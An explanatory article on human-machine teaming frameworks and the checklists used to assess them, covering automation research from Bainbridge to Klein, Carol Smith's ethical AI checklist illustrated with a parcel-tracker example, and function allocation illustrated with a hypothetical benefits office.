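# Human-machine teaming frameworks for AI systems and the checklists used to assess them

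## What human-machine teaming frameworks are for

In human-machine teaming, people and a machine pursue the same goal, both affect the situation, and coordinate their actions. A flight crew and an autopilot can form such a team, as can a programmer and an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and uses tools with limited human direction. A human-machine teaming framework is an organised set of aims, concepts and methods for designing or judging such a team. A checklist breaks those aims down into statements or questions that an assessor answers one by one. Much of the thinking behind frameworks and checklists comes from aviation, industrial process control and the armed forces, where engineers had been automating parts of people's jobs for decades before the present generation of AI.

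The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) set out the three conditions in that definition in its April 2024 guidance on testing human systems integration. Human systems integration means designing and maintaining technology so that people can do their tasks with it effectively and safely. The following month, CDAO (2024) announced a set of test frameworks covering human systems integration, the AI model, its integration with other systems, and its use in operations.

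The conditions exclude some things that help people. A soldier may depend heavily on a map, but a map does nothing by itself, so the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) counts it as a tool. An airbag acts for the driver's benefit, but too fast for anybody to coordinate with it. A machine counts as "pursuing a goal" if somebody has set it to work towards the result that the people want, whatever goes on inside it.

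Other sources define human-machine teams differently. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) urges the Defense Department to include AI agents with no physical form, such as decision-support software. Under the CDAO's conditions, a program that only makes recommendations is a borderline case, since it changes the situation only through the person who takes its advice. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, requires extensive interaction between the person and the system, beyond the person simply using it to get a task done. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, are stricter still and use the term only when the division of tasks shifts as the work goes on. The choice of definition matters to an assessor because it determines which systems get a team assessment.

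### From a principle to a measurement

The literature on human-machine teaming includes five things that are easy to confuse: principles, frameworks, requirements, checklist items and measurements. An aviation problem shows how they differ. Ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, and the autopilot corrects more and more for the imbalance, so the crew sees a level aircraft. When the autopilot reaches the limit of what it can correct, the crew has to take over an aircraft that is already in trouble. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) report in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* that this pattern has contributed to several accidents and incidents. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

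| | What it is | In the icing case |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | A broad aim | The crew stays in control of the aircraft. |
| Framework | An organised set of aims, concepts and methods | Control depends on observability (how far people can see what the machine is doing and why) and directability (how easily they can redirect, override or stop it). Designers should work on both with pilots, and test both in flight conditions. |
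| Requirement | A statement of what a particular system must do, which a tester can test | When the autopilot is using over 60% of its available correction to hold the wings level, it shall alert the crew within two seconds and show which way it is pushing. |
| Checklist item | One statement or question that an assessor answers | An instructor watches recordings of 20 simulated icing flights. Did the crew name the problem before the autopilot disengaged in at least 18? |
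| Measurement | What the assessor observed | Crews named the problem in 13 of the 20. |

The autopilot in this example could fully meet its requirement while the team still failed. Klein and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They write that the usual engineering solution, an alarm with a fixed threshold, tends in practice to go off too early, and therefore too often, or too late to be useful. A vaguer checklist item ("Does the autopilot keep the crew informed?") would have hidden the failure, since the developer could point to the alert and answer yes.

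### Too much reliance, too little, and the work left over

Human-machine teaming frameworks exist because people and automation fail together in ways that neither would alone. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes two cases. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. This was over-reliance, which means accepting the machine's output when it is wrong. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit as a result of this under-reliance, which means rejecting the machine's output when it is right.

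Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper gave the field much of its vocabulary, called relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". They used a third term, "abuse", for when managers and designers automate a function without due regard for the people who remain, leaving the operator's role as a by-product of the automation. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often do both. The frameworks are therefore meant to produce calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand, rather than simply more trust or less.

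The work that automation leaves to people is the older and probably deeper problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who think operators are unreliable and try to remove them still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

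Operators need manual skill to take over from automation, but this skill fades without practice, so even an experienced operator may have lost it after years of monitoring. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Takeovers also usually happen when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

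Watching an automated system is also hard, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Keeping a log does not help much, since operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that it is deciding correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

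Adding a person to check the machine can make performance worse. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the largest investment in training that person.

### From levels of automation to team players

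Engineers first tried to manage the division of work between people and machines with a scale. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, listed ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does the whole job until it is ready for the computer to carry out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it selects an action and gives the person time to stop it. At level 10 the computer does the whole job if it decides the job should be done, and tells the person only if it decides the person should know.

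The scale spread much further than its makers intended. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) quotes Sheridan's surprise, in 2000, at how seriously people had taken the descriptions. He also quotes a 2012 US Defense Science Board report that judged levels of autonomy unproductive as a scientific basis for planning development. Tsamados and colleagues add that nobody has produced proper guidance on how to choose a level for a given setting or change it when the setting changes. A level also records only who acts, not whether the person can tell what the machine is doing, which was the problem in both the *Royal Majesty* and icing autopilot cases.

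Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must build in observability and directability from the start. Two years later, Klein and colleagues asked more broadly what people need from each other when they work together, and how far a machine could provide it. They identified four requirements. Participants must agree, often tacitly, to work together and to warn the others before dropping out, which they call the Basic Compact. Participants must also be able to predict one another, redirect one another, and maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they all share.

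One example involves no AI. During an army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander telephoned a member of his staff to make sure he had seen it. The commander could not tell from the display who had noticed the event.

From the four requirements came ten challenges for machines. To be a team player, an intelligent agent would have to:

- enter into a Basic Compact
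- model what the others intend and are doing
- be predictable
- be directable
- make its own status and intentions obvious
- interpret the others' signals
- negotiate goals
- plan collaboratively
- help to manage attention
- help to keep down the cost of coordinating

Some items on this list conflict with each other. The more a system adapts to its operator, the harder it becomes to predict, and the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in return. Klein and colleagues offered the list partly as a blueprint for designing and evaluating intelligent systems, and current teaming checklists serve much the same purpose.

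By 2022, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, was reviewing the whole field for military use. The committee judged that a human-AI team will outperform people or AI working alone only if the people can understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. It also found that existing evaluations did not adequately cover the support and coordination an AI system contributes as a teammate.

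### Teammate or tool

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that computers are not teammates, collaborators or partners, and that designers who think of them that way build worse systems. By contrast, *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, had described machines that would work "less like tools and more like teammates". Shneiderman's main argument is that the ten levels trained designers to see an unnecessary trade-off, because putting human control and automation on one scale means that more of one is less of the other. He treats them as two separate dimensions, so a designer can aim for a great deal of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control than a bare hand does.

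His cautionary case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail, so they left it out of the pilots' manual, and nobody trained the pilots to override it. In a later piece quoted by the National Academies committee, he also worries that users who hear the word "teammate" may expect what no designer can deliver. When a system is treated as a tool, it is clear who is responsible for the result.

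Klein and colleagues, founders of the teaming literature, conceded in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compacts that people make with one another. They wrote that agents might one day be team members in the way that a young child or a novice can be. AI agents can do far more now than in 2004, but the concession was about their reliability as partners, which greater capability does not by itself provide.

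Tsamados and colleagues make the best case on the other side by arguing against supervision. A supervisor has to notice when something is wrong and step in, which requires knowing what normal behaviour looks like. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems, can produce different outputs from the same input, and their range of possible behaviour is enormous, so there may be no stable picture of normal to compare against. They also work at a speed and scale that a person cannot check. Yet they depend on people more than older automation did, since somebody has to prompt them, verify the output and try again. Because the person is already a participant, Tsamados and colleagues want control to come from the collaboration itself, through four things: a shared picture of the task and of each party's limits, two-way communication, commitment to agreed actions,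 and conventions that develop with practice.

This argument gives stronger reasons to doubt supervision than to adopt teaming. Tsamados and colleagues call the shared picture arguably the hardest of the four for foundation models to meet, because of the same unpredictability that prevents effective supervision. They report that research on teaming has mostly pursued performance and paid little attention to control. They also cite a review of 76 experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, which found a severe lack of testing in real-world settings, as most of the work used simulations and computer games. They accept that supervision could return as the main approach if more predictable kinds of AI displace foundation models.

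The National Academies committee defends the team metaphor on narrower ground. It calls a unit a team when its members depend on each other and have distinct roles, and it points out that armed forces have long worked with dogs and sea mammals. In this sense, "teammate" does not mean human-like or equal in authority, and the committee advises against giving AI systems human features, which it considers misleading. The word also does not imply any loss of human control. Who commands whom is a separate question, and the literature generally accepts that a person should be in charge. The committee admitted that AI systems in 2022 fell well short of good teammates, and that it was not clear whether models of human or human-animal teams fit human-AI teams at all, but it still wanted to keep the good teammate as a standard.

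An experiment the committee describes suggests why the standard is useful. Three-member crews, each including a synthetic agent, controlled a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could communicate in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what its teammates needed to know, so they had to ask, which slowed the work on each target. The human members then began to behave the same way, and coordination broke down across the crew. An assessor who had tested only the agent's language or only the pilots' skill would have missed this failure. Shneiderman could also fairly take the experiment as evidence that machines make poor teammates.

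The choice of metaphor therefore changes what goes on the checklist. An assessor who regards the system as a tool asks whether the user can see what it is doing, steer it and override it, whether the manual covers its failures, whether it keeps an audit trail, and which person is responsible. An assessor who regards it as a teammate asks the same questions, and also whether it offers information before anyone requests it, signals when it is nearing its limits, and adjusts when roles change. IDA concludes that testers must measure the team as well as the machine and the person.

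Even people who dislike the word "team" have reason to accept IDA's point. In *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, Singh (2025) compared ways of combining a person with an AI system in a testbed involving improvised explosive devices. Changing only how they were combined changed the results significantly, while technical performance stayed the same. Shneiderman's objection is strongest on what a product promises its users and who is responsible for it, but it is no reason to leave coordination untested.

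### Who uses the frameworks

Design teams and engineers are the first users of human-machine teaming frameworks. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, comes from the US research organisation MITRE and is for developers, systems engineers and the people who draft requirements. It groups the research under ten themes and supplies requirements that a project can adapt.

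The CDAO's guidance is written for testers, as is the US Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development. The guidebook lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the things to test while the system and the plan for using it can still change, because finding a mismatch later means costly rework.

Buyers can use the same material when they write a contract. The National Academies committee recommended that an AI system's performance specification include measures of how it supports coordination, much as armed forces assess the skills of the people they send into the field. Regulators are less directly involved. Shneiderman includes the US agencies for medical devices, aviation and road safety, along with standards organisations, auditors and insurers, among the independent bodies whose oversight can make it reasonable to trust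 a system.

These groups work with the system at different times, and the later ones have to work with what the earlier ones decided. A tester can discover that nobody decided who is allowed to overrule the machine, but by then the designers may have built the interface around an assumption about who it is. The Software Engineering Institute's framework for ethical AI design therefore begins with what the design team has to agree on.

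## Agreeing on values and responsibilities before design

Carol Smith, who studies human-machine interaction at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, published the framework in October 2019. The US Defense Department funds the institute, and Smith's work there includes helping soldiers with no computing background understand and control AI systems. In a podcast interview, Experiencing Data's *What Can Carol Smith’s Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us* (2020), she said she had come from Uber's self-driving car unit, where she studied how operators could tell what the car would do next.

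*Designing Trustworthy AI* (Smith, 2019) offers a framework for teams that develop AI systems, particularly for government and public services, where one system can affect a large part of the population. Smith based it on a review of existing ethical codes and of best practice in human-computer interaction and software development, so it rests on professional advice rather than experiments. A team that follows it agrees on a set of ethics, works through four themes, and does research along the way to learn what people need and what worries them. Usability testing, for example, can show whether the intended users understand how the system works.

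A companion document, the "Checklist and Agreement", breaks the themes into items for the team to review and agree to. The Software Engineering Institute (2020) presented the framework on its own podcast, where it emphasised diverse teams and ethical standards and said the aim was trustworthy systems that make soldiers more effective.

### Why the checklist comes with a set of ethics

The checklist items cover what a team should protect, but they give little help when two of them conflict. For example, a camera above the front door makes parcels safer but the neighbours' movements less private. The team has to say which of these it values more before it can decide how much of the street to film.

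That is one reason to agree on a set of ethics first, and *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences* (Smith, 2022) gives others. Smith says a shared set evens out cultural differences within the team, counterbalances industry pressure and the pace of change, and gives people explicit permission to question the wider implications of their work. The permission is probably the most useful of these in practice. An engineer who thinks a feature will hurt somebody can point to a principle her manager has already accepted, which is easier than defending a personal doubt to colleagues with a deadline.

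Smith puts forward the ten principles of the Montréal Declaration for responsible AI: well-being, respect for autonomy, protection of privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, inclusion of diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. These principles do not specify what to build, and Smith describes the checklist as bridging the gap between "do no harm" and reality. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues similarly write that many organisations have published AI principles that are too abstract to put into practice easily, and that some have therefore produced checklists.

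Teams can choose a different set of ethics, which makes the result harder to assess. The Defense Department, for example, has its own AI principles, and Smith stresses their requirement that humans stay in control. A defence contractor using those principles and a city housing office using the Montréal list could both complete the same checklist in good faith but mean different things by a "respectful" system. An assessor should find out which ethics the team adopted before reading its answers.

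To start the discussion, Smith asks teams what matters to them, who might be harmed, what their system must never do, who gains or loses power because of it, and how they will tell whether they are making progress. She takes the question about power from Pratyusha Kalluri, who argues that people should ask how AI shifts power rather than whether it is good or fair.

The question about lines can produce rules that an assessor can use later. *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences*, an essay that makes a similar case to user-experience designers, gives two examples of what a code of ethics might contain: humans will always be responsible for decisions about human life, and the AI will do no human harm. An assessor could find a system in breach of the first, but the second is much less useful because, as the essay concedes, most systems can do some harm.

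### The four themes, applied to a parcel tracker

Smith explains the themes with an imaginary product called SmartPackage. It tracks online orders for people at home, alerts them when a parcel arrives, shows them pictures of where it is, and manages returns.

The theme "accountable to humans" requires that people have ultimate control over the system and be able to monitor and control risk. A person must be responsible for any final decision that affects somebody's life, quality of life, health or reputation. When the system makes a significant decision, people must be able to get an explanation and to override, appeal or reverse the decision. The team must also define explicitly which responsibilities belong to the system and which belong to people.

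Explanation, override, appeal and reversal are separate safeguards, and each needs its own design. Suppose SmartPackage turns away a parcel that the householder wanted. She can override the refusal only if the alert reaches her while the courier is still at the door. An explanation may help her change a setting for next time, but it won't bring the parcel back. To offer an appeal, the company needs an employee with the authority to review her case. Reversal depends on the carrier, which the design team doesn't control. A team that works this out before design can still decide that the system should never refuse a parcel without asking the householder.

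Smith's own SmartPackage examples under this theme are milder. She lists the ability to turn notifications on and off and to control what the camera captures. Camera control matters for privacy, but both are settings, and a team that considered only settings could miss the decisions the system makes by itself. Her questions about responsibility are more searching. She asks whether the system or the consumer adds new purchases, which of them adds new vendors, and which determines when to send an alert. If nobody answers the vendor question, the designers may assume the consumer checks each new shop, while the consumer assumes the system has done it.

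Under "cognizant of speculative risks and benefits", the team tries to identify the full range of harmful and beneficial uses, along with unintended consequences, and then plans for the bad ones. The plan has to cover who can report a problem and to whom, whether anyone can turn the system off, who must be told, and what turning it off would lead to. *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences* gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to post racist abuse, and the essay blames the team for failing to anticipate this and so having no plan for it.

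Shutting a system down can do damage, so the team has to consider who would lose access or service. If SmartPackage were shut down, a consumer whose returns it was managing might miss a refund deadline. Teams can also easily forget to include an off switch. Brian O'Neill, who interviewed Smith for Experiencing Data, joked that a system might lack one because "it wasn't a requirement".

The theme "respectful and secure" covers the values of humanity, ethics, equity, fairness, accessibility, diversity and inclusion. It also includes more concrete duties: the team must respect privacy and data rights, make the system robust, valid and reliable, and provide security that people can understand. Smith connects security with ease of use, because people who find a system hard to use securely may write their login details on a sticky note where others can see them. For SmartPackage, she asks who has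 access to the shipments and their contents, who has access to the pictures and the address, how the company uses that information, and how it protects the consumer's personal details.

These questions suit a parcel tracker, where the main danger is a leak, but they would not be enough for a system that ranks or selects people. *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences* describes a recruitment system at Amazon that learned to prefer male candidates and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Keeping applicants' data secure would not have prevented this. The team would have needed to ask the essay's questions about where the data comes from, what is missing from it, and how it is biased.

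"Honest and usable" requires the system to identify itself as AI and the team to be open about the system's biases and problems. Smith thinks every system has some bias and that some of it is useful, so she wants teams to reduce only the unintended or harmful kind and to show users that they know about the rest. She gives no SmartPackage questions for this theme, but a team could ask whether the alert tells the consumer that the system has only inferred from a picture that her parcel has arrived. It could also ask whether the company warns buyers if the camera performs badly on a dark porch and, if a chatbot handles returns, whether the consumer knows that it is a chatbot.

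Smith's January 2022 wording said the team should value transparency "with the goal of engendering trust", so a product that persuaded people to trust it too much could have passed. In her later slides, *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, Smith (2022) changed the goal to calibrated trust and added that the team should be open about the system's boundaries and about unfamiliar scenarios. She also tightened the privacy item to say that a team should collect only the data it needs.

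Smith gives an example of how openness about a system's limits can help. She heard a speaker describe a system for assessing candidates that was heavily biased when assessing certain individuals. Its users knew this, so they used it for some candidates, because it was faster, and deliberately didn't use it for others. The story is second-hand and includes no figures, but it illustrates calibrated trust well.

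### Imagining how the system could go wrong

A team focused on how its product should work will overlook most of the risks in the second theme, so Smith recommends two exercises that require people to speculate. A team can do both before it has built anything.

In abusability testing, which the designer Dan Brown popularised, a team takes a scenario and considers the good the system could do, then what could happen if somebody hacked it, turned it off by accident, or deliberately used it to hurt someone. Smith applies this to a new SmartPackage feature for reporting delivery problems. The team asks what limits the feature has, how people could misuse or abuse it, and what the implications and risks are. For example, a customer might file false reports to get refunds, or a neighbour with a grudge might report the courier.

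The other exercise comes from Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics, and is named after the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. The team invents an episode about its own product. In Smith's example, the designers built SmartPackage for one person, but households with several people start using it. It rejects parcels addressed to the others and reports them to the carriers as errors, which causes more frustration. Her outline ends with "And then…", and the team continues the story.

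The episode exposes an assumption about who lives in the house that the designers could have made without noticing. It also raises the issue of accountability again, because the people who lose their parcels never agreed to use SmartPackage and may have no account through which to appeal. Smith supplies prompts for teams that run short of ideas: What happens if the electricity goes out, or there's no Wi-Fi or phone signal? What if devices can charge themselves? What if somebody has hacked you?

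The risks a team finds depend heavily on who is in it. Smith gives the example of couples who share the passwords to a smart thermostat and speakers. A violent partner who leaves can still change the temperature and volume remotely and make the other's life unbearable. Smith expects people who have experienced abuse or stalking to think of this much sooner than people who have never feared for their safety. A violent ex-partner with a SmartPackage login would get pictures of the front door and a record of what arrives there.

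Smith's argument for mixed teams extends to people's work experience. O'Neill, a former touring musician, asked what he could contribute to a military system. Smith replied that he knew about cramming too many people and too much equipment into a vehicle, which is how soldiers often travel.

Even a mixed team is a small sample. Smith tells teams to take the perspective of people in frequently marginalised groups, but a team can do that sincerely and still get it wrong. She also recommends research with the people who will use the system, which is a better source. However, the people harmed may not be users, as the SmartPackage household shows, so the team would have to seek them out as well. Colleagues also have to feel able to speak. Smith makes leaders responsible for that, because people are unlikely to ask an awkward question if they expect to be punished for it.

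All this takes time, and Smith wants teams to spend it at the very start. If they wait, earlier decisions may rule out the changes they need, as happens when developers leave accessibility until the end. She thinks taking three weeks over a release instead of two is worthwhile if it protects people. She accepts that the effort should vary with the risk. O'Neill suggested a quick first check for ethical problems, with deeper work only if the project raises any. Smith found that reasonable as long as the team really thinks through the worst cases during the check. Projects that use personal information, affect the public, or enter an area with a known history of bias, such as US mortgages, need the deeper work.

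### What an outsider could check

A good discussion may be enough for the team, but a buyer or tester who arrives later needs something to examine. The items differ greatly in how much evidence they provide, and the table sorts the main ones.

| Theme | An outsider could check | Records only an intention |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable to humans | Users can get an explanation of a significant decision, override it, appeal against it and reverse it. A document assigns each responsibility to the system or to a person. | Humans have ultimate control. |
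| Cognizant of speculative risks and benefits | A plan names who can report a problem, who receives the report, who can turn the system off and who must hear about it. | The team identifies the full range of harms and benefits. |
| Respectful and secure | The system collects only the data it needs. Users can understand the security measures. | The team holds the values of humanity, equity, fairness and inclusion. |
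| Honest and usable | The system identifies itself as AI. The team tells users about its known limits. | The team values transparency and overcommunicates about problems. |

The items in the middle column need different kinds of checking. An outsider can use SmartPackage for five minutes to confirm that it identifies itself as AI. To check the override, they would have to arrange for a parcel to be refused and see whether a householder can reverse the refusal in time. They can read the shutdown plan in an afternoon, but they can't tell whether it works unless the company runs a drill, preferably at a weekend.

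Even these items leave a lot to the team's judgment. The requirement to explain and reverse decisions applies only to significant ones, and the team judges which those are. If an outsider complains that nobody can appeal against a refused parcel, the developers can answer that refusing a parcel is not a significant decision. The team also judges what data the system "needs". An item such as "robust, valid and reliable" is an aspiration until somebody makes it testable by naming the conditions and the acceptable error rate, and the checklist leaves that work to its users.

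The right-hand column has a different problem. An outsider cannot confirm that a team has identified the full range of harms, because any harms the team missed are not on its list. A reviewer can ask to see the list and check whether it includes the obvious harms. That would be a fair test of effort, but the item is worded as a much stronger claim.

### A checklist for starting conversations

Smith would probably not be troubled by much of this, because she designed the checklist mainly as a prompt for conversation, not as an inspection tool. She told Experiencing Data that it helps people frame the conversations they need to have with their team, and her later slides introduce it under the heading "Prompt conversations". She also says that it supports inspection and planning for harm.

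This is a good defence for a team that has not started designing, because there is no system to test and any threshold would be a guess. Some of the questions also have no single answer that fits every product. When O'Neill said that the right amount of information to show a user could not be a checklist item, Smith agreed, because a technician repairing a system needs very different information from the person who uses it. A broad item such as "humans have ultimate control" can be useful at this stage if it leads two colleagues to discover that they had different humans in mind.

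The defence is much weaker when the checklist goes to somebody outside the team, because a completed checklist looks the same whether the team argued for two days or ticked the boxes in ten minutes. There are also several items that no team would answer no to, such as whether it values transparency. If a team wants to use the checklist as evidence, it should record what it decided under each item and why, including what it decided not to build. For SmartPackage, "the consumer approves each new vendor, because we cannot detect fraudulent shops reliably" is more useful to a tester than any number of ticks. How binding the team's agreement is when a deadline arrives depends on who can act on a breach.

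Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the framework in use. SmartPackage is only an illustration, so there is no evidence on whether teams with the checklist find more risks than teams without it, or change their designs when they do. A modest trial could test this by giving a dozen teams the same brief and half of them the checklist, then having independent reviewers count the harms that each team found and dealt with. Smith's own job is not a demanding test either, since she mostly works on early prototypes. She told Experiencing Data that this spares her the schedule pressure that can make ethics work feel like a delay, though she had seen it in other jobs. By October 2023, she and two colleagues were discussing how to measure the trustworthiness of an AI system, in a podcast from the Software Engineering Institute (2023).

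The case for the checklist is therefore that it is sensible and takes little effort. That is enough reason to use it at the start of a project, but not to accept a completed copy as proof that a system is safe.

### Describing the collaboration first

Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, published its *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019) a month before Smith's paper. Unlike Smith's list, its 36 questions are meant to identify the characteristics that distinguish one kind of human-AI collaboration from another. For instance, one person using an AI on a shopping website needs different features from a group of people sitting in a self-driving car. Over 30 experts from technology, academia and civil society contributed to the work.

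Partnership on AI also collected seven case studies, in which practitioners described a technology, such as a virtual assistant or a mental health chatbot, and then answered the questions about it. The answers are descriptions, so a system cannot pass or fail. With Smith's items, by contrast, a team commits to measures such as a way to appeal against a decision.

A team could sensibly use the Partnership's questions before Smith's. Describing SmartPackage as a collaboration would require naming its participants, which might bring the rest of the household to the team's attention before the *Black Mirror* exercise. The description would also give the team something concrete to discuss under Smith's item on responsibilities. For that item, the team must write down whether the system or the consumer adds a new vendor, but the item includes no method for choosing between them.

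## Dividing the work between people and the machine

Function allocation is the engineering term for assigning each piece of work to a person, the machine or both. The design team lists the tasks and records who can do each one, who has the authority to do it, and who answers for the outcome. The team should do this before anyone designs a screen or plans the staffing, since both depend on the answers.

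The three answers can easily differ. Being able to do a task takes skill, information and time. Authority is permission to act, which for software mostly means the records it can change and the payments it can release. Answering for the outcome means having to justify it and put it right. A person or an organisation has to do this, because an AI system cannot be fully responsible for a decision, as Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in their review *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*.

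### A hypothetical benefits office

A hypothetical office that pays welfare benefits uses software, the aid, to compare each new claim with the office's records of earnings and addresses. The aid recommends either "pay" or "refer for review", and a caseworker sees the recommendation and decides. If she refers the claim, a specialist asks for more evidence and the claimant waits weeks for the money. If she pays a claim she should have referred, the office may later have to recover money the claimant has already spent.

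| Task | Who can do it | Who has authority | Who answers for the outcome | Work that the allocation creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with the records | The aid, in seconds; the caseworker, in ten minutes | The aid | The caseworker | She has to check comparisons that she did not make. |
| Keep the records up to date | The records team | The records team | The caseworker, when a claimant complains | She has to find out how old each record is. |
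| Decide whether to pay or refer | The caseworker | The caseworker | The caseworker | None, if she has time to read the claim. |
| Explain the decision to the claimant | The caseworker, if she can see what the recommendation rested on | The caseworker | The caseworker | She has to work out why the aid recommended it. |
| Notice that the aid refers one group of claimants too often | An analyst with results from every caseworker | Nobody | The head of the office | Somebody has to collect the results and study them. |
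| Switch the aid off | The supplier | The head of the office | The head of the office | Caseworkers see errors first, so they need a way to report them. |

The last column is the reason to draw up the table. In the first row, the aid has the authority to make the comparison, but the caseworker is responsible for the result. She therefore has to find out what the aid did, monitor how well it works, and step in when it goes wrong. The original list of tasks left out this monitoring, so she has been given no time for it.

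*Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) distinguishes taskwork, which achieves the team's goals, from teamwork, which coordinates the people and machines doing the taskwork. Allocating taskwork among them creates teamwork. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a guide dog. The dog finds the way for a blind person, who then has the new task of controlling where the dog goes.

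A manager who counts only taskwork will conclude that the aid saves almost ten minutes a claim. Feigh and Pritchett's requirements would correct this, because whoever receives an allocation must be able to perform all the functions together, including the teamwork, as well as each one separately. The caseworker can perform each function in her rows, but perhaps not all of them for every claim in a day.

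According to *Models for responsibility assignment*, a chart of who is responsible for what can also expose duties that nobody holds, duties that the wrong party holds, and people who hold too many duties. The benefits table has all three problems. Nobody has the authority to look for unfair patterns, the caseworker answers for records that another team keeps, and her name fills most of the fourth column. The office could fix the second problem by making the records team answer for stale records. Fixing the first will take some of an analyst's time.

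### Three ways to decide who does what

The oldest method is to give each task to people or machines, whichever is better at it. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed the strengths of each. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. By this method, the aid would compare records, and the caseworker would judge whether an odd-looking claim had an innocent explanation.

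Fitts's list is quick to use and needs no finished design, so it is a reasonable way to start filling in the "who can do it" column. However, it is out of date, because language models now recognise patterns and improvise, and it is too general, because a designer has to compare this aid with these caseworkers. It also doesn't cover how people and the machine will work together once they have their tasks. Johnson and colleagues quote March, Simon and Guetzkow's observation that the assignment problem, taken literally, makes problems of coordination disappear.

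Levels of automation are better suited to the authority column. If the caseworker's click releases the payment, the aid is at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the aid pays after an hour unless she objects, it is at level 6. The best thing about levels is that a lawmaker or a buyer can put that difference into a rule in one sentence. But the scale doesn't account for how much time she has, so the aid is at level 5 whether she has ten minutes for each claim or ten seconds.

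Some designers let the level of automation change while the system is running, so that the machine takes over more when the person is busy. Johnson and colleagues, who had worked extensively on such systems, found that the main difficulty was knowing what to adjust and when, especially because it is hard to predict how a change will affect everything else.

Their alternative starts from interdependence, meaning the relationships through which the parties manage what they need from each other. Some of these dependencies are "hard", because the work cannot proceed without them. Others are "soft", meaning they are helpful but not necessary, such as a colleague mentioning that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they manage the soft dependencies.

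Their interdependence analysis table breaks the work into small tasks and lists what each requires. For each task, the designers consider several arrangements, each with a different party doing the task and the others helping. They then give each party a colour that shows how well it can do the task or help with it.

| Colour | For the party doing the task | For a party that might help |
|---|---|---|
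| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | Must help, or the task fails |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Suppose the benefits aid has to read scanned payslips and sometimes misreads a faint one. The designers rate the aid yellow for doing the task, and they rate the caseworker yellow for helping, because she can look at the scan herself. If they want to use her help, the design must meet three requirements that they would not have found by just assigning the reading to the aid. She must be able to see the scan next to the figure the aid took from it (observability). The aid must flag faint scans consistently, so that she knows when to look (predictability). She must also be able to correct the figure and get a new recommendation (directability).

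Johnson and colleagues tested the method in a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams from eight countries operated a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk over rough ground, drive a vehicle and connect a hose. DARPA restricted communication with the robot to encourage autonomous designs. Johnson's team accepted the penalty for communicating more and designed its system so that the robot and operator worked together. The team came first with 52 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

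The hose task shows what the analysis can reveal. The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt and playing it back. This kept failing because the robot could not verify its own grip and the playback gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then played the script one step at a time, so the operator could see a bad grip coming but could only abort. The version that worked let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. In the five hose runs of the contest, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

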